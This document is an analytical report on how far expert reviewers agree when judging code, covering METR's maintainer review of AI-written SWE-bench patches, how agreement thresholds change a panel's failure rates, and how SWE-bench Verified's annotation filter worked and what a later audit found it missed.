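|---|---|---|---|
| Nova (OpenStack) | 21,224 | 32% | 2.7% |
| Neutron (OpenStack) | 9,936 | 37% | 2.8% |
| QtBase (Qt) | 12,459 | 19% | 1.3% |
| Qt Creator (Qt) | 6,075 | 15% | 1.1% |

Depending on the project, between about one patch in seven and more than one in three drew opposing scores. Such conflicts are more than ten times rarer if only a −2 counts as an objection. Most of that drop could occur because few people can give a −2 and they seldom do, so it may not show that engineers agree much better about blocking issues than about lesser faults.

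The percentages are not the kind of agreement rates kappa requires, because reviewers could see each other's scores. In 70% of the divergent patches, the positive score came before the negative one. Hirao and colleagues suggest that some reviewers feel pressure to raise objections when a merge is near. But the method misses disagreement spread across different revisions of a patch.

These projects often merged patches that a reviewer had objected to. When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, they eventually merged the patch 71% of the time on average. Some objections had little to do with the code. Among abandoned patches, those with strongly divergent scores more often had external problems, such as a clash with the release schedule or a competing patch for the same problem. An evaluator who took every negative score to mean that an expert had found an error would record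 many failures that the projects themselves did not recognise.

*The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement Among Reviewers* (Hirao, Ihara and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of the same communities, suggests that authors should choose reviewers who often agree with others' decisions. This may help a project finish its reviews, but an evaluator who picked a panel this way would get a higher kappa by leaving out the people who disagree.

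### What panels have agreed on

In several recent studies, people judged software independently, so their agreement can be measured more directly. Besides the checking programs in SWE-CC, these studies cover three quite different kinds of question.

For *OneCodeReviewBench*, Mohebifar and Bit (2026) wrote small, artificial code-review problems with explicit criteria for the answer. The typical problem has two files and 27 lines of code. One problem is to count how many times some code directly calls a particular function, and another is to decide whether two tasks will block each other forever. One of the paper's authors answered 150 problems, and two paid engineers each answered a different 50 of them.

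Erata and colleagues assembled two panels of specialists in modernising old mainframe software. The first panel, of three people, sorted questions about a program into business behaviour, which a replacement system should preserve, and technical noise. The second panel, made up of the same three people and two others, reviewed reports that a written description had missed or misstated something in the code, and decided whether each report was genuine or a false positive.

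In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) asked two raters who hadn't worked on the tool being tested to judge whether pull requests contained evidence that somebody had checked the change. The raters labelled four aspects of each of 25 pull requests, 13 by agents and 12 by people. They gave each aspect one of four labels: both the work and a matching check are present, only the work, only the check, or not applicable. Dautovi and Wu treated a kappa of 0.61 as the minimum agreement needed to use the labels for testing a tool.

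| Study | Judges | What they decided | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Two engineers | Whether a program enforces a written rule | 150 | 94%, kappa 0.72 |
| Mohebifar and Bit | One author and one of two engineers | The answer to a bounded question about code | 100 | 85% |
| Erata and colleagues, relevance | Three specialists | Whether a question concerns business behaviour | 19 | 90%, kappa 0.77 |
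| Erata and colleagues, findings | Five specialists | Whether a reported defect is genuine | 18 | 61%, kappa 0.13 |
| Dautovi and Wu | Two raters | Whether a pull request contains matching evidence of a check | 100 labels on 25 pull requests | Kappa 0.154 |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Three experts | Whether a review comment is a bug, a suggestion or noise | 60 | 48% to 75% per pair |

Mohebifar and Bit's 85% agreement rate counts abstentions as cases without agreement. Of the 100 cases, the two answers matched in 85 and differed in seven, and the second engineer declined to answer the other eight. Agreement was 92% among the cases both engineers answered. The engineers could use AI help, and nobody recorded when they did, so using the same assistant may have made some answers more alike.

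The figures for both of Erata and colleagues' panels exclude items that any panelist rated "unclear". If "unclear" is counted as a separate label, kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.64 for the panel of three and from 0.13 to 0.04 for the panel of five.

The panel of five is the closest of these to the "most senior engineers" rule. Of the 18 findings that all five people decided, six were unanimous. The reported average implies that one more split four to one and the other eleven split three to two. A majority rule would have produced a verdict on all 18, but in those eleven cases, one reviewer changing their vote would have reversed it.

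Ratings of general quality also vary a good deal. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020), in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, collected expert opinions on how easy Java code would be to maintain. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) reports that 70 professional developers contributed about 2,000 assessments, which varied substantially. According to the dataset's page at the Technical University of Munich, disagreement between evaluators "occurs frequently".

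The average expert nevertheless matched the panel's consensus fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.88. (F1 combines the share of correct items that a judge finds with the share of the judge's picks that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But the experts' own ratings went into the consensus, so the score probably overstates how well an expert would match a panel they weren't on.

Agreement is even weaker on code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function. When 63 developers judged pieces of code for ten types of smell, their agreement was only slight or fair by Fleiss' kappa, depending on the smell.

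### Do narrower questions bring more agreement?

The results suggest that engineers agree more on narrow, checkable questions than on overall judgements. This is to be expected, because a disagreement on any narrow question can lead to a disagreement on the overall judgement. Dang and colleagues' reviewers answered three narrow questions about each checking program before they accepted or rejected it. They disagreed on one program about whether it encoded the right rule, on six about whether it applied the rule to the right things, and on three about whether it distinguished compliance from violation. They disagreed on the overall verdict for nine programs, close to the total of ten disagreements on the narrow questions.

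A decision to merge has many more parts. Suppose it depends on ten separate concerns, two reviewers agree on each concern 96% of the time, and a disagreement on any one of them leads to opposite verdicts. If the disagreements are independent, the reviewers will reach the same verdict on only about 66% of patches (0.96^10). Real reviewers weigh concerns against each other, so agreement should fall less than this.

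Overall verdicts can also hide disagreement. Ana and Ben have 100% raw agreement on blocking the shop's patch, but they disagree about both of its faults.

A narrow question does not guarantee agreement. One of Dautovi and Wu's four questions was whether a change to a program's logic came with a test of that logic. This question is concrete enough that their tool answers it with a mechanical rule based on the changed files and the names of existing tests. Yet kappa did not exceed 0.184 on any of the four questions. The raters may have disagreed about what counts as a relevant test, or about when the question applied.

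Erata and colleagues' panel of five is a better test, because the same people answered the same narrow yes-or-no question about different material. On seven findings about the content of records and the rules for editing or looking them up, 34 of the 35 votes were "genuine". On ten findings about screens and navigation, the panel cast 24 votes for "genuine" and 24 for "false positive", with two abstentions. The specialists agreed on which data rules a new system must keep, but not on which screens.

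Agreement therefore seems to depend less on the size of a question than on whether the reviewers share a standard for answering it. SWE-CC's reviewers did, because they compared each program with a quoted rule. Dang and colleagues had also removed any rule that only human opinion could settle, including rules whose failure condition needed a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate". Their 94% agreement shows that engineers can apply a written standard consistently, but it doesn't show how well they would agree about the removed rules. Many complaints in code review depend on that kind of opinion.

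These comparisons are also rough because the studies used different people, code and sets of labels, and some had very few items. An estimate from 18 findings could easily change a lot with another 18.

### Why reviewers disagree

The threshold rule treats a fault as probably a matter of taste if only one reviewer in five objects to it. But the other four may have overlooked the fault, lacked the context to recognise it, or understood the question differently. An evaluator has to know which happened, because an agreement threshold is a sensible filter only for matters of taste.

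Overlooked faults are the easiest to recognise afterwards, because reviewers usually change their minds once somebody points out the evidence. If Chloe were the only reviewer to try a postcode from the region that the shop's new function garbles, the first vote would be one to four, but it would probably become unanimous after she showed the others. Specialists also overlook faults. Erata and colleagues' panel of three flagged six answers about a program as wrong. An AI model that later checked the code rejected all six objections and found an off-by-one error that none of the specialists had flagged (a boundary of 500 instead of 501, or the reverse).

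Reviewers made some of those mistaken objections because they had not seen the relevant source code. Similarly, several of the eight abstentions in Mohebifar and Bit's study occurred because the engineer did not know the programming language or framework. For design problems, knowledge of the particular system seems to matter as well as general experience. *Understanding Code Smell Detection via Code Review* (2021) cites a survey that found both critical to identifying code smells.

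When everyone involved knows the project, open disagreement about smells is much less common. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) looked at reviews in OpenStack and Qt where a reviewer had pointed out a smell, and found that developers disagreed in 81 of them (5%). This probably underestimates private disagreement, because an author who wants a patch merged has good reason not to argue.

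Some disagreement remains even when everyone has seen the same facts. One reviewer gave a patch to QtBase a +2, and another gave it a −2 because he or she wanted it to do more before the project accepted it. They argued about this for five days and never agreed. A month later the author abandoned the patch, and did not submit another to the project. The reviewers had different standards for how complete a change should be, and as far as the record shows, neither had missed anything.

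In a simpler example from Hozano, one developer may think that any function of more than 100 lines is too long, and another may not. Maintainers can even disagree with their own project's past decisions. METR found that maintainers accepted only about 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

Dautovi and Wu's raters also seem to have had different standards. The published error counts imply that one rater gave the label for "work and matching check both present" 51 times out of 100, and the other gave it 22 times. With rates that different, their kappa would have been low even if they had ranked the pull requests in the same order.

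Ambiguous instructions can produce the same pattern even when reviewers share the same standards. One of Mohebifar and Bit's problems asked for a count but did not say whether to leave out code nested inside other functions, so a reviewer's answer differed from the stored one. Another problem did not say which category took priority when two applied. Mohebifar and Bit looked for the same omissions elsewhere and found 36 affected problems. More reviewers would not have helped, because each would have had to guess the missing rule.

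Clear instructions help only if raters follow them. Dautovi and Wu told their raters not to consider whether a project had merged a pull request. When judging whether a stated requirement had been met, one rater nevertheless found matching evidence in 20 of the 21 merged pull requests and only one of the four unmerged ones, a gap of 70 percentage points. The other rater's gap was 12 points. If both raters had let the outcome guide them, they would have agreed more often, but their labels would have been worse.

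## What happened when maintainers reviewed code that had passed its tests?

METR (2026) estimates that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The study is the most direct comparison so far between test results and expert judgment. But the estimate includes a correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency, and that correction requires more assumptions than it first appears to.

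### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The AI patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

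The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and maintainers saw them only in a pilot and a later check. In the main analysis, METR assumed that a maintainer would reject any patch that failed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, a random half of the human-written changes for these tasks.

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state at the time of each task. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They knew that humans had written some of the patches but not which ones. They may have guessed, since AI code often has a recognisable style and the gold patches were already part of their projects.

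The maintainers had no continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader and asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. This helped the agents considerably, given that METR's August 2025 review had found inadequate tests in nearly every patch examined.

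Five models attempted the same tasks, so a maintainer could see several attempts to fix the same bug. The reviews ran in waves, with each task appearing at most once per wave, and METR found no sign that maintainers grew harsher or more lenient from one wave to the next.

Each patch apparently got one review, since even scikit-learn's two maintainers randomly split the patches between them. The study therefore doesn't measure how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch.

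### What the maintainers refused

The maintainers' average merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the models' average test score. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, so maintainers would have merged a patch on about 21% of tasks, or roughly 37% of the patches that had passed.

Maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written "gold" patches and nearly two-thirds of the AI patches that passed the tests. These proportions are more informative than the raw gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate, which is easy to misread because it is almost as large for the human patches. All of the gold patches pass the tests, but maintainers accepted only 68% of them, a gap of 32 points. After METR adjusts for the human acceptance rate, the average gap for AI patches is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

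Maintainers who refused a patch in this study were asking for changes, not rejecting it for good. If Ben asked the online shop's agent to undo its edit to the invoice file, the agent could probably do so in a minute, and he might then merge the patch. The patch would still count as refused, because agents had only one attempt. METR therefore does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints.

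Maintainers chose between three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of the core functionality, meaning that the patch had bugs or did not resolve the reported problem. The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but maintainers also found more core failures among its test-passing patches.
- Claude Opus 4 got few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.
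- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, although it had 61 test-passing patches to Claude Opus 4's 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 63. Tests alone would have shown almost no difference between the three.

In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul argues that the complaints about quality reflect taste, because good and bad style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion. He also notes that maintainers rarely rejected a patch because it broke other code.

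Earlier research partly supports him. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of test-passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect, and another in which 12.75% of an older agent's patches were incorrect but passed. Both rates are far below the 63% of test-passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected. The comparison is loose because the agents and methods differ, but it suggests that many of the rejected patches did what the bug report asked.

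A meaningful share of the refusals were for basic functional errors rather than matters of taste, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a test-passing patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The raw gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8, but the adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores.

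The size of the gap also varied between projects.

| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn. Pytest may have stricter standards, or its tests may miss more. But only one person reviewed its patches, so the difference could also come from that reviewer being strict.

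### What dividing by 0.68 assumes

METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, the share of gold patches that the maintainers accepted (32 of 47). If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores stay the same because every gold patch passes the tests.

Maintainers accepted the model's patches half as often as human ones, and that comparison needs no further assumptions. But METR also describes the comparison as adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, which suggests that half of the model's patches really were good enough to merge. Supporting that conclusion requires two error rates, and the study properly measured only one.

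Suppose that maintainers accept a share *c* of good patches (the correct-acceptance rate) and a share *w* of bad ones (the wrong-acceptance rate). If a share *t* of all the patches is good, then

observed acceptance = c × t + w × (1 − t)

and solving for *t* gives

t = (observed acceptance − w) / (c − w)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that it works only if *c* is greater than *w*, which means the judge does better than guessing.

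Dividing by 0.68 is the special case where *w* is zero, meaning maintainers never accept a bad patch. An observed 34% then becomes 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, the 34% becomes (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%.

The table applies the same formula to the study's averages. The calculation includes only patches that passed the tests, because a patch that failed them could not be wrongly accepted.

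| Bad patches that maintainers accept | True share of good patches if they accept 34% | True share of good patches among those that passed the tests | Average gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 55% | 25 points |
| 10% | 41% | 47% | 29 points |
| 20% | 29% | 36% | 36 points |

The first gap differs slightly from the published 24.2 points because the calculation uses rounded averages. Correcting for any wrong acceptances would make the gap larger, so METR's headline figure is a conservative estimate in this respect.

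The 31 patches that had failed the tests give weak evidence about *w*. They covered 27 tasks, and maintainers approved a failing patch for only one of them (3.7%). METR treats that case as a mistake by the tests, but it could equally be a mistake by the maintainer. Either way, wrong acceptances look uncommon. But the sample was small and not random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%. A patch that fails its tests is also presumably easier to recognise as bad than one that passes with a subtle fault.

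The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to accept good AI work as good human work. If they recognised their own projects' code, or disliked the style of AI code, the rate at which they accept good AI patches would be lower than 0.68. If it were 0.55, for example, about 68% of the test-passing patches would be good and the gap would shrink to about 18 points.

On the other hand, the maintainers may have been right to refuse some gold patches. Cognition's audits for FrontierCode kept finding subtle problems in merged code. If five of the 47 gold patches were bad and the maintainers refused all five, they accepted 32 of the 42 good ones, or 76%. The gap would then grow to about 28 points.

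Real projects treat agents' and humans' changes differently when they know who wrote them. *Merged, Not Measured* compared 1,059 pull requests from agents with 953 from humans in five repositories during the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the humans'. When someone other than the author had approved a request, the merge rates were 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Without that approval, they were 12% and 61%.

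Many of those humans were probably trusted members who could merge their own work, so merge records partly reflect the author's standing. This is a good reason to hide who wrote the code in an evaluation.

Even a perfect adjustment would correct only the total. It wouldn't identify which refused patches were good, so an evaluator who needs ground truth for individual patches has to get more reviews of them.

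### How much can 47 patches support?

METR acknowledges that its confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from 32 accepted patches out of 47, which is compatible with a long-run rate of about 54% to 80%. Depending on the true rate, adjusting an observed 34% for the baseline could give anything from 43% to 63%.

Uncertainty in the baseline adds a standard error of about 3 points to the average gap, slightly more than the 2.7 points METR reports from other sources of error. If the two are independent, the 95% interval widens from about 19–29 points to about 16–32, which is still clearly above zero. An error in the baseline wouldn't change the order of the models either, because it would rescale all their scores by the same factor.

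A smaller effect might be indistinguishable from zero after the two-rate correction. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a comparison between two groups of AI responses, with 48 calibration items per group. The difference fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The paper concludes that 48 items per group are too few for a precise corrected figure.

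The correction also becomes less stable as reviewers get worse at telling good work from bad. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), its variance grows with the inverse square of *c* − *w*. If maintainers accept 68% of good patches, the variance roughly doubles when they also accept 20% of bad ones rather than none.

A more complete method would measure both error rates and account for their uncertainty in the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 simulated samples, the researchers redrew both rates as well as the papers. A similar study of maintainers would need patches that pass their tests but have known faults.

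None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of maintainers. Four other maintainers might have accepted a different share of both kinds of patch, and having the same four review more patches would not show that difference.

### Good patches that the tests may have failed

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, which assumes that the tests never fail a patch a maintainer would merge. It defended this assumption partly by noting that engineers had screened the benchmark for unfair tests.

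The later audit of 138 often-failed tasks weakens that defence. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published two weeks before the maintainer study, reports serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) searched published attempts for sound patches that unfair tests had rejected. From 30 leading submissions, it collected 2,186 patches that had failed a test of the requested change without breaking anything else. It then relaxed suspect tests and regraded patches. Between 32% and 72% of the regraded patches changed from fail to pass, depending on the comparison. These rates overstate how many good patches the original tests had rejected, because a relaxed test passes more patches even when the original was fair.

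The gap METR found between the test pass rate and the maintainers' merge rate would be smaller if the tests wrongly failed some patches. If maintainers would have merged 10% of the AI patches that failed the tests, the gap would fall from about 25 points to about 19. METR made a similar correction using its own estimate of 3.7%, and the results barely changed. The true rate for these three projects could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to close the gap.

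OpenAI also found that three later models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks, presumably because they had seen those tasks in training. If the five models in the maintainer study had also memorised some answers, their patches would have looked better to maintainers than their work on new problems would.

The absolute scores also warrant caution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the software that runs the agents. Maintainers reviewed patches from the older software, which may have limited the models' performance. METR guesses that this lowered the test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates about equally.

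### Time horizons and the weak evidence on trends

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
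| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon roughly sevenfold. The precise numbers deserve little weight, because the benchmark gives task lengths only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and covers a narrow span of lengths. Several estimates extrapolate beyond the data. METR considers the large difference between the columns robust, but not any difference in how fast the horizons grow.

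The trend in acceptance rates is uncertain. Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than test scores.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis by Entropic Thoughts, goes further and concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared several lines by how well each predicted one model's acceptance rate when fitted to the others. A flat line had the lowest squared error (0.0100), followed by a line with one step (0.0117) and a steady upward slope (0.0129).

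These scores are too close to support the conclusion. The flat line typically misses by about 10 percentage points and the slope by about 11, while each model's adjusted rate has a sampling error of about 6 points. With only five results, the flat line also has the advantage of needing only one number to be estimated. The data are compatible with either no improvement or a substantial one. The newest model they cover was released in September 2025.

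By contrast, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks gaps of two to ten times close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months, The Decoder reports. At that pace, a sevenfold gap would take about 8 to 17 months to close. But this assumes that the horizon based on maintainers' reviews grows as fast as other measures of capability, which the study could not establish.

### Would the result hold for current agents?

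The study's tasks were old and small, with gold patches averaging about 17 changed lines, and all five models are now well behind the best available. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with current models. Lu and colleagues built FrontierCode partly in response to such findings. It tests newer models against maintainers' written criteria, but its tasks and scoring are too different for a direct comparison.

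One maintainer's experience suggests that AI-written fixes have improved. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives for his terminal software involve AI. He writes that AI-written fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. He gives no acceptance rates, and people may have checked or revised many of those fixes before submitting them.

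Andrei Maxim, a developer whom LeadDev interviewed, found that the results matched his experience, but he objected that he never uses an agent's first answer without verifying it, a step that METR's design leaves out. METR suggests a study closer to his way of working, which would compare how long agents and humans take to finish a patch when both can respond to review.

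## How does the choice of threshold change the result?

In METR's study, a single maintainer apparently reviewed each patch, so one person's objection was enough to reject it. An evaluator with a panel has to decide how many reviewers must agree that the work failed and how serious a problem must be to count as a failure. Either choice can move the result by tens of percentage points. The evaluator can use probability theory to calculate much of the agreement threshold's effect in advance, but can learn the severity threshold's effect only by applying two different severity thresholds to the same work.

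### Any, most or all of three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers judge patches independently, and each of them wrongly objects to 10% of sound patches. In general, if each of *n* reviewers objects with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *j* of them object is

P(j objections) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*. Adding up the terms from the agreement bar to *n* gives the chance that the panel fails the patch. With three reviewers the sums are short:

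- If any objection counts, a sound patch passes only when all three reviewers accept it, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The panel wrongly fails the other 27.1%.
- If a majority must object, the panel wrongly fails a patch when two reviewers object (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or when all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%.
- If all three must object, the panel wrongly fails 0.1³ = 0.1%.

A higher threshold misses more real faults, so it keeps looking better only if those misses are ignored. We assume each reviewer notices 70% of real faults. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical 100 patches, 20 of them faulty.

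| Objections needed | Sound patches wrongly failed | Faulty patches wrongly passed | Failures reported per 100 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 2.7% | 41 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% | 18 |
| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% | 7 |

The agent's reported failure rate is 41%, 18% or 7% depending on the threshold, even though the reviewers and patches are the same in every row. Under the any-reviewer rule, more than half of the reported failures are sound patches. The majority rule comes close to the true 20%, but partly by luck, because the roughly four faulty patches it passes are partly cancelled out by the roughly two sound ones it fails.

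The error rates of each rule also depend on the size of the panel. With five of these reviewers instead of three, the any-reviewer rule wrongly fails 41% of sound patches, and the unanimity rule wrongly passes 83% of faulty ones. The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than it did with three reviewers, wrongly failing 0.9% of sound patches and wrongly passing 16% of faulty ones.

That improvement requires each reviewer to be more likely than not to notice the fault. If a fault is subtle enough that each reviewer has only a 30% chance of spotting it, a majority of three catches it 22% of the time and a majority of five only 16%. Adding reviewers to a majority vote therefore makes it less likely to catch faults like the garbled postcodes in the online shop.

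### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Real reviewers probably don't make mistakes independently, because they read the same description and tend to check the same things. If three reviewers always made the same mistakes, all three rules would give the same results as a single reviewer, wrongly failing 10% of sound patches and wrongly passing 30% of faulty ones.

For a case in between, suppose the reviewers all reach the same verdict on half of the patches and judge the other half independently.

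| Objections needed | Wrongly failed: independent | Wrongly failed: half shared | Wrongly passed: independent | Wrongly passed: half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27% | 19% | 3% | 16% |
| Two of three | 3% | 6% | 22% | 26% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5% | 66% | 48% |

Both extreme rules lose much of their advantage. Evaluators require unanimity to avoid failing good work, but the rate of that mistake rises about fiftyfold. The any-reviewer rule, which they choose to avoid missing faults, now misses 16% of them.

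*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* contains a measured example, though its judges were AI models. Two models looked for unfairly strict tests in 94 tasks whose tests were known to be fair. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged four tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 17, including the same four. Requiring the models to agree therefore gave the same result as using Claude alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of tasks flagged by both would have been less than one.

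Those four flags may not all be mistakes. In each case, both models pointed to a specific detail that the tests required but the description did not specify, such as the exact wording of an error message. The tasks counted as fair because human annotators had found no problem and nearly all leading agents passed. When independent judges disagree with a label for the same reason, the evaluator should probably recheck it.

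### Can five people speak for most engineers?

Panels can also give the wrong answer when no reviewer has made a mistake, because "most senior engineers would object" is a claim about all senior engineers and a panel is a small sample of them. If 60% of all senior engineers would object to a patch, the patch is a failure under the rule, but a majority of a random panel of five would object only 68% of the time. That figure rises to 75% with 11 reviewers, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

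Showing that a majority exists takes even more people. Telling 60% agreement from 50% requires a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points, and therefore roughly a hundred reviewers. Even that many would give a statistically convincing answer only about half the time. Getting one four times out of five would take nearly 200.

Lopsided votes are more informative. If engineers were evenly split, all five reviewers on a panel would object about 3% of the time, so a unanimous five is fairly good evidence that most engineers would object. But at least four of the five would object 19% of the time, so four reviewers finding an error in the shop's patch is weak evidence about engineers in general. A panel of three is too small to establish a majority even when it is unanimous, because all three would object 12.5% of the time if engineers were evenly split.

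Small panels can misstate an agent's failure rate under a majority rule, even when they review many patches. If every patch an agent wrote would bother 30% of engineers, its failure rate under the "most engineers" rule should be zero, but majority votes by panels of five would fail 16% of its patches, and panels of three would fail 22%. The average share of reviewers who objected would still be close to 30%, so small panels distort that average much less than they distort the failure rate.

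### What other rules would have done to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that the agreement threshold matters in practice. OpenAI screened 1,699 tasks for the benchmark in 2024 and removed any task that received even one severity rating of 2 or more. Annotators rated the issue description and the tests separately, after passing a qualifying exercise based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

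The severity threshold fell between 1 and 2. Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, tests scored a 1 if they might miss "some unusual solutions" and a 2 if they might miss "some perfectly reasonable solutions". An issue description scored a 1 if it left gaps but had a sensible interpretation, and a 2 if it was vague and left room for ambiguity. Whether a task was kept could therefore depend on whether one of three annotators thought an alternative solution was unusual or reasonable.

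OpenAI reports that annotators flagged 38.3% of tasks for the issue description and 61.1% for the tests. It also released the individual labels, which *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses to develop an automated checker. The counts in that paper show that requiring all three annotators to object would have left only 61 tasks flagged for the issue description and 321 for the tests. The annotators split on the description in about 589 tasks and on the tests in about 718.

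A majority rule would have removed the tasks that two or all three annotators objected to. The number with two objections can be estimated from Krippendorff's alpha for the labels, which is 0.21 for the descriptions and 0.41 for the tests. Alpha depends on how often annotators disagreed and how many objections they made in total. The number of split tasks gives the disagreement, so the total number of objections can be calculated from alpha, and from that the number of split tasks with two objections rather than one.

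| Objections needed | Removed for the issue description | Removed for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three (OpenAI's rule) | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| Two of three (estimate) | about 12% | about 38% |
| All three | 3.6% | 18.9% |

Some tasks had both problems, so a majority rule would have removed between 38% and 50% of tasks, not counting the few that OpenAI excluded for other reasons. OpenAI's rule removed 68.3%. A majority rule would have left the benchmark's creators roughly 850 to 1,050 tasks to choose from, instead of about 540.

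Under OpenAI's rule, an issue description was rejected if any of its three annotators objected, and 38.3% of tasks drew at least one objection. If the annotators had objected at random at the same overall rate, about 44% would have. These figures are close enough that whether a description survived must have depended a good deal on which three people read it.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) applied the same guidelines to 2,456 tasks in other programming languages, but used two annotators, who then discussed their labels and agreed on one. It kept 1,632 tasks, removing about a third. Before the discussion, both annotators had objected to the description in about 3.5% of tasks and to the tests in about 19%, nearly the same as the unanimous rates in the table. The tasks and annotators were different, so this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the two projects discarded such different shares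 of their tasks largely because they handled disagreement differently.

OpenAI's filter also changed the scores. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in the filtered one, each time using the open-source agent software that gave it the highest score. Scores also rose within individual difficulty bands, so the filter did more than remove hard tasks. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the filter removed impossible tasks.

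The any-reviewer rule removed bad tasks, but it also removed tasks that an experienced engineer could have handled with a little judgment. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a benchmark filtered this way contains mostly clearly written problems with unambiguous solutions, unlike the problems engineers usually face.

### The flaws that a strict filter missed

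In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 surviving tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts.

Besides the overly strict tests described earlier, 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but the task described only one of them. Agents often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

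All of the roughly 82 flawed tasks had got past three annotators, any of whom could have vetoed them.

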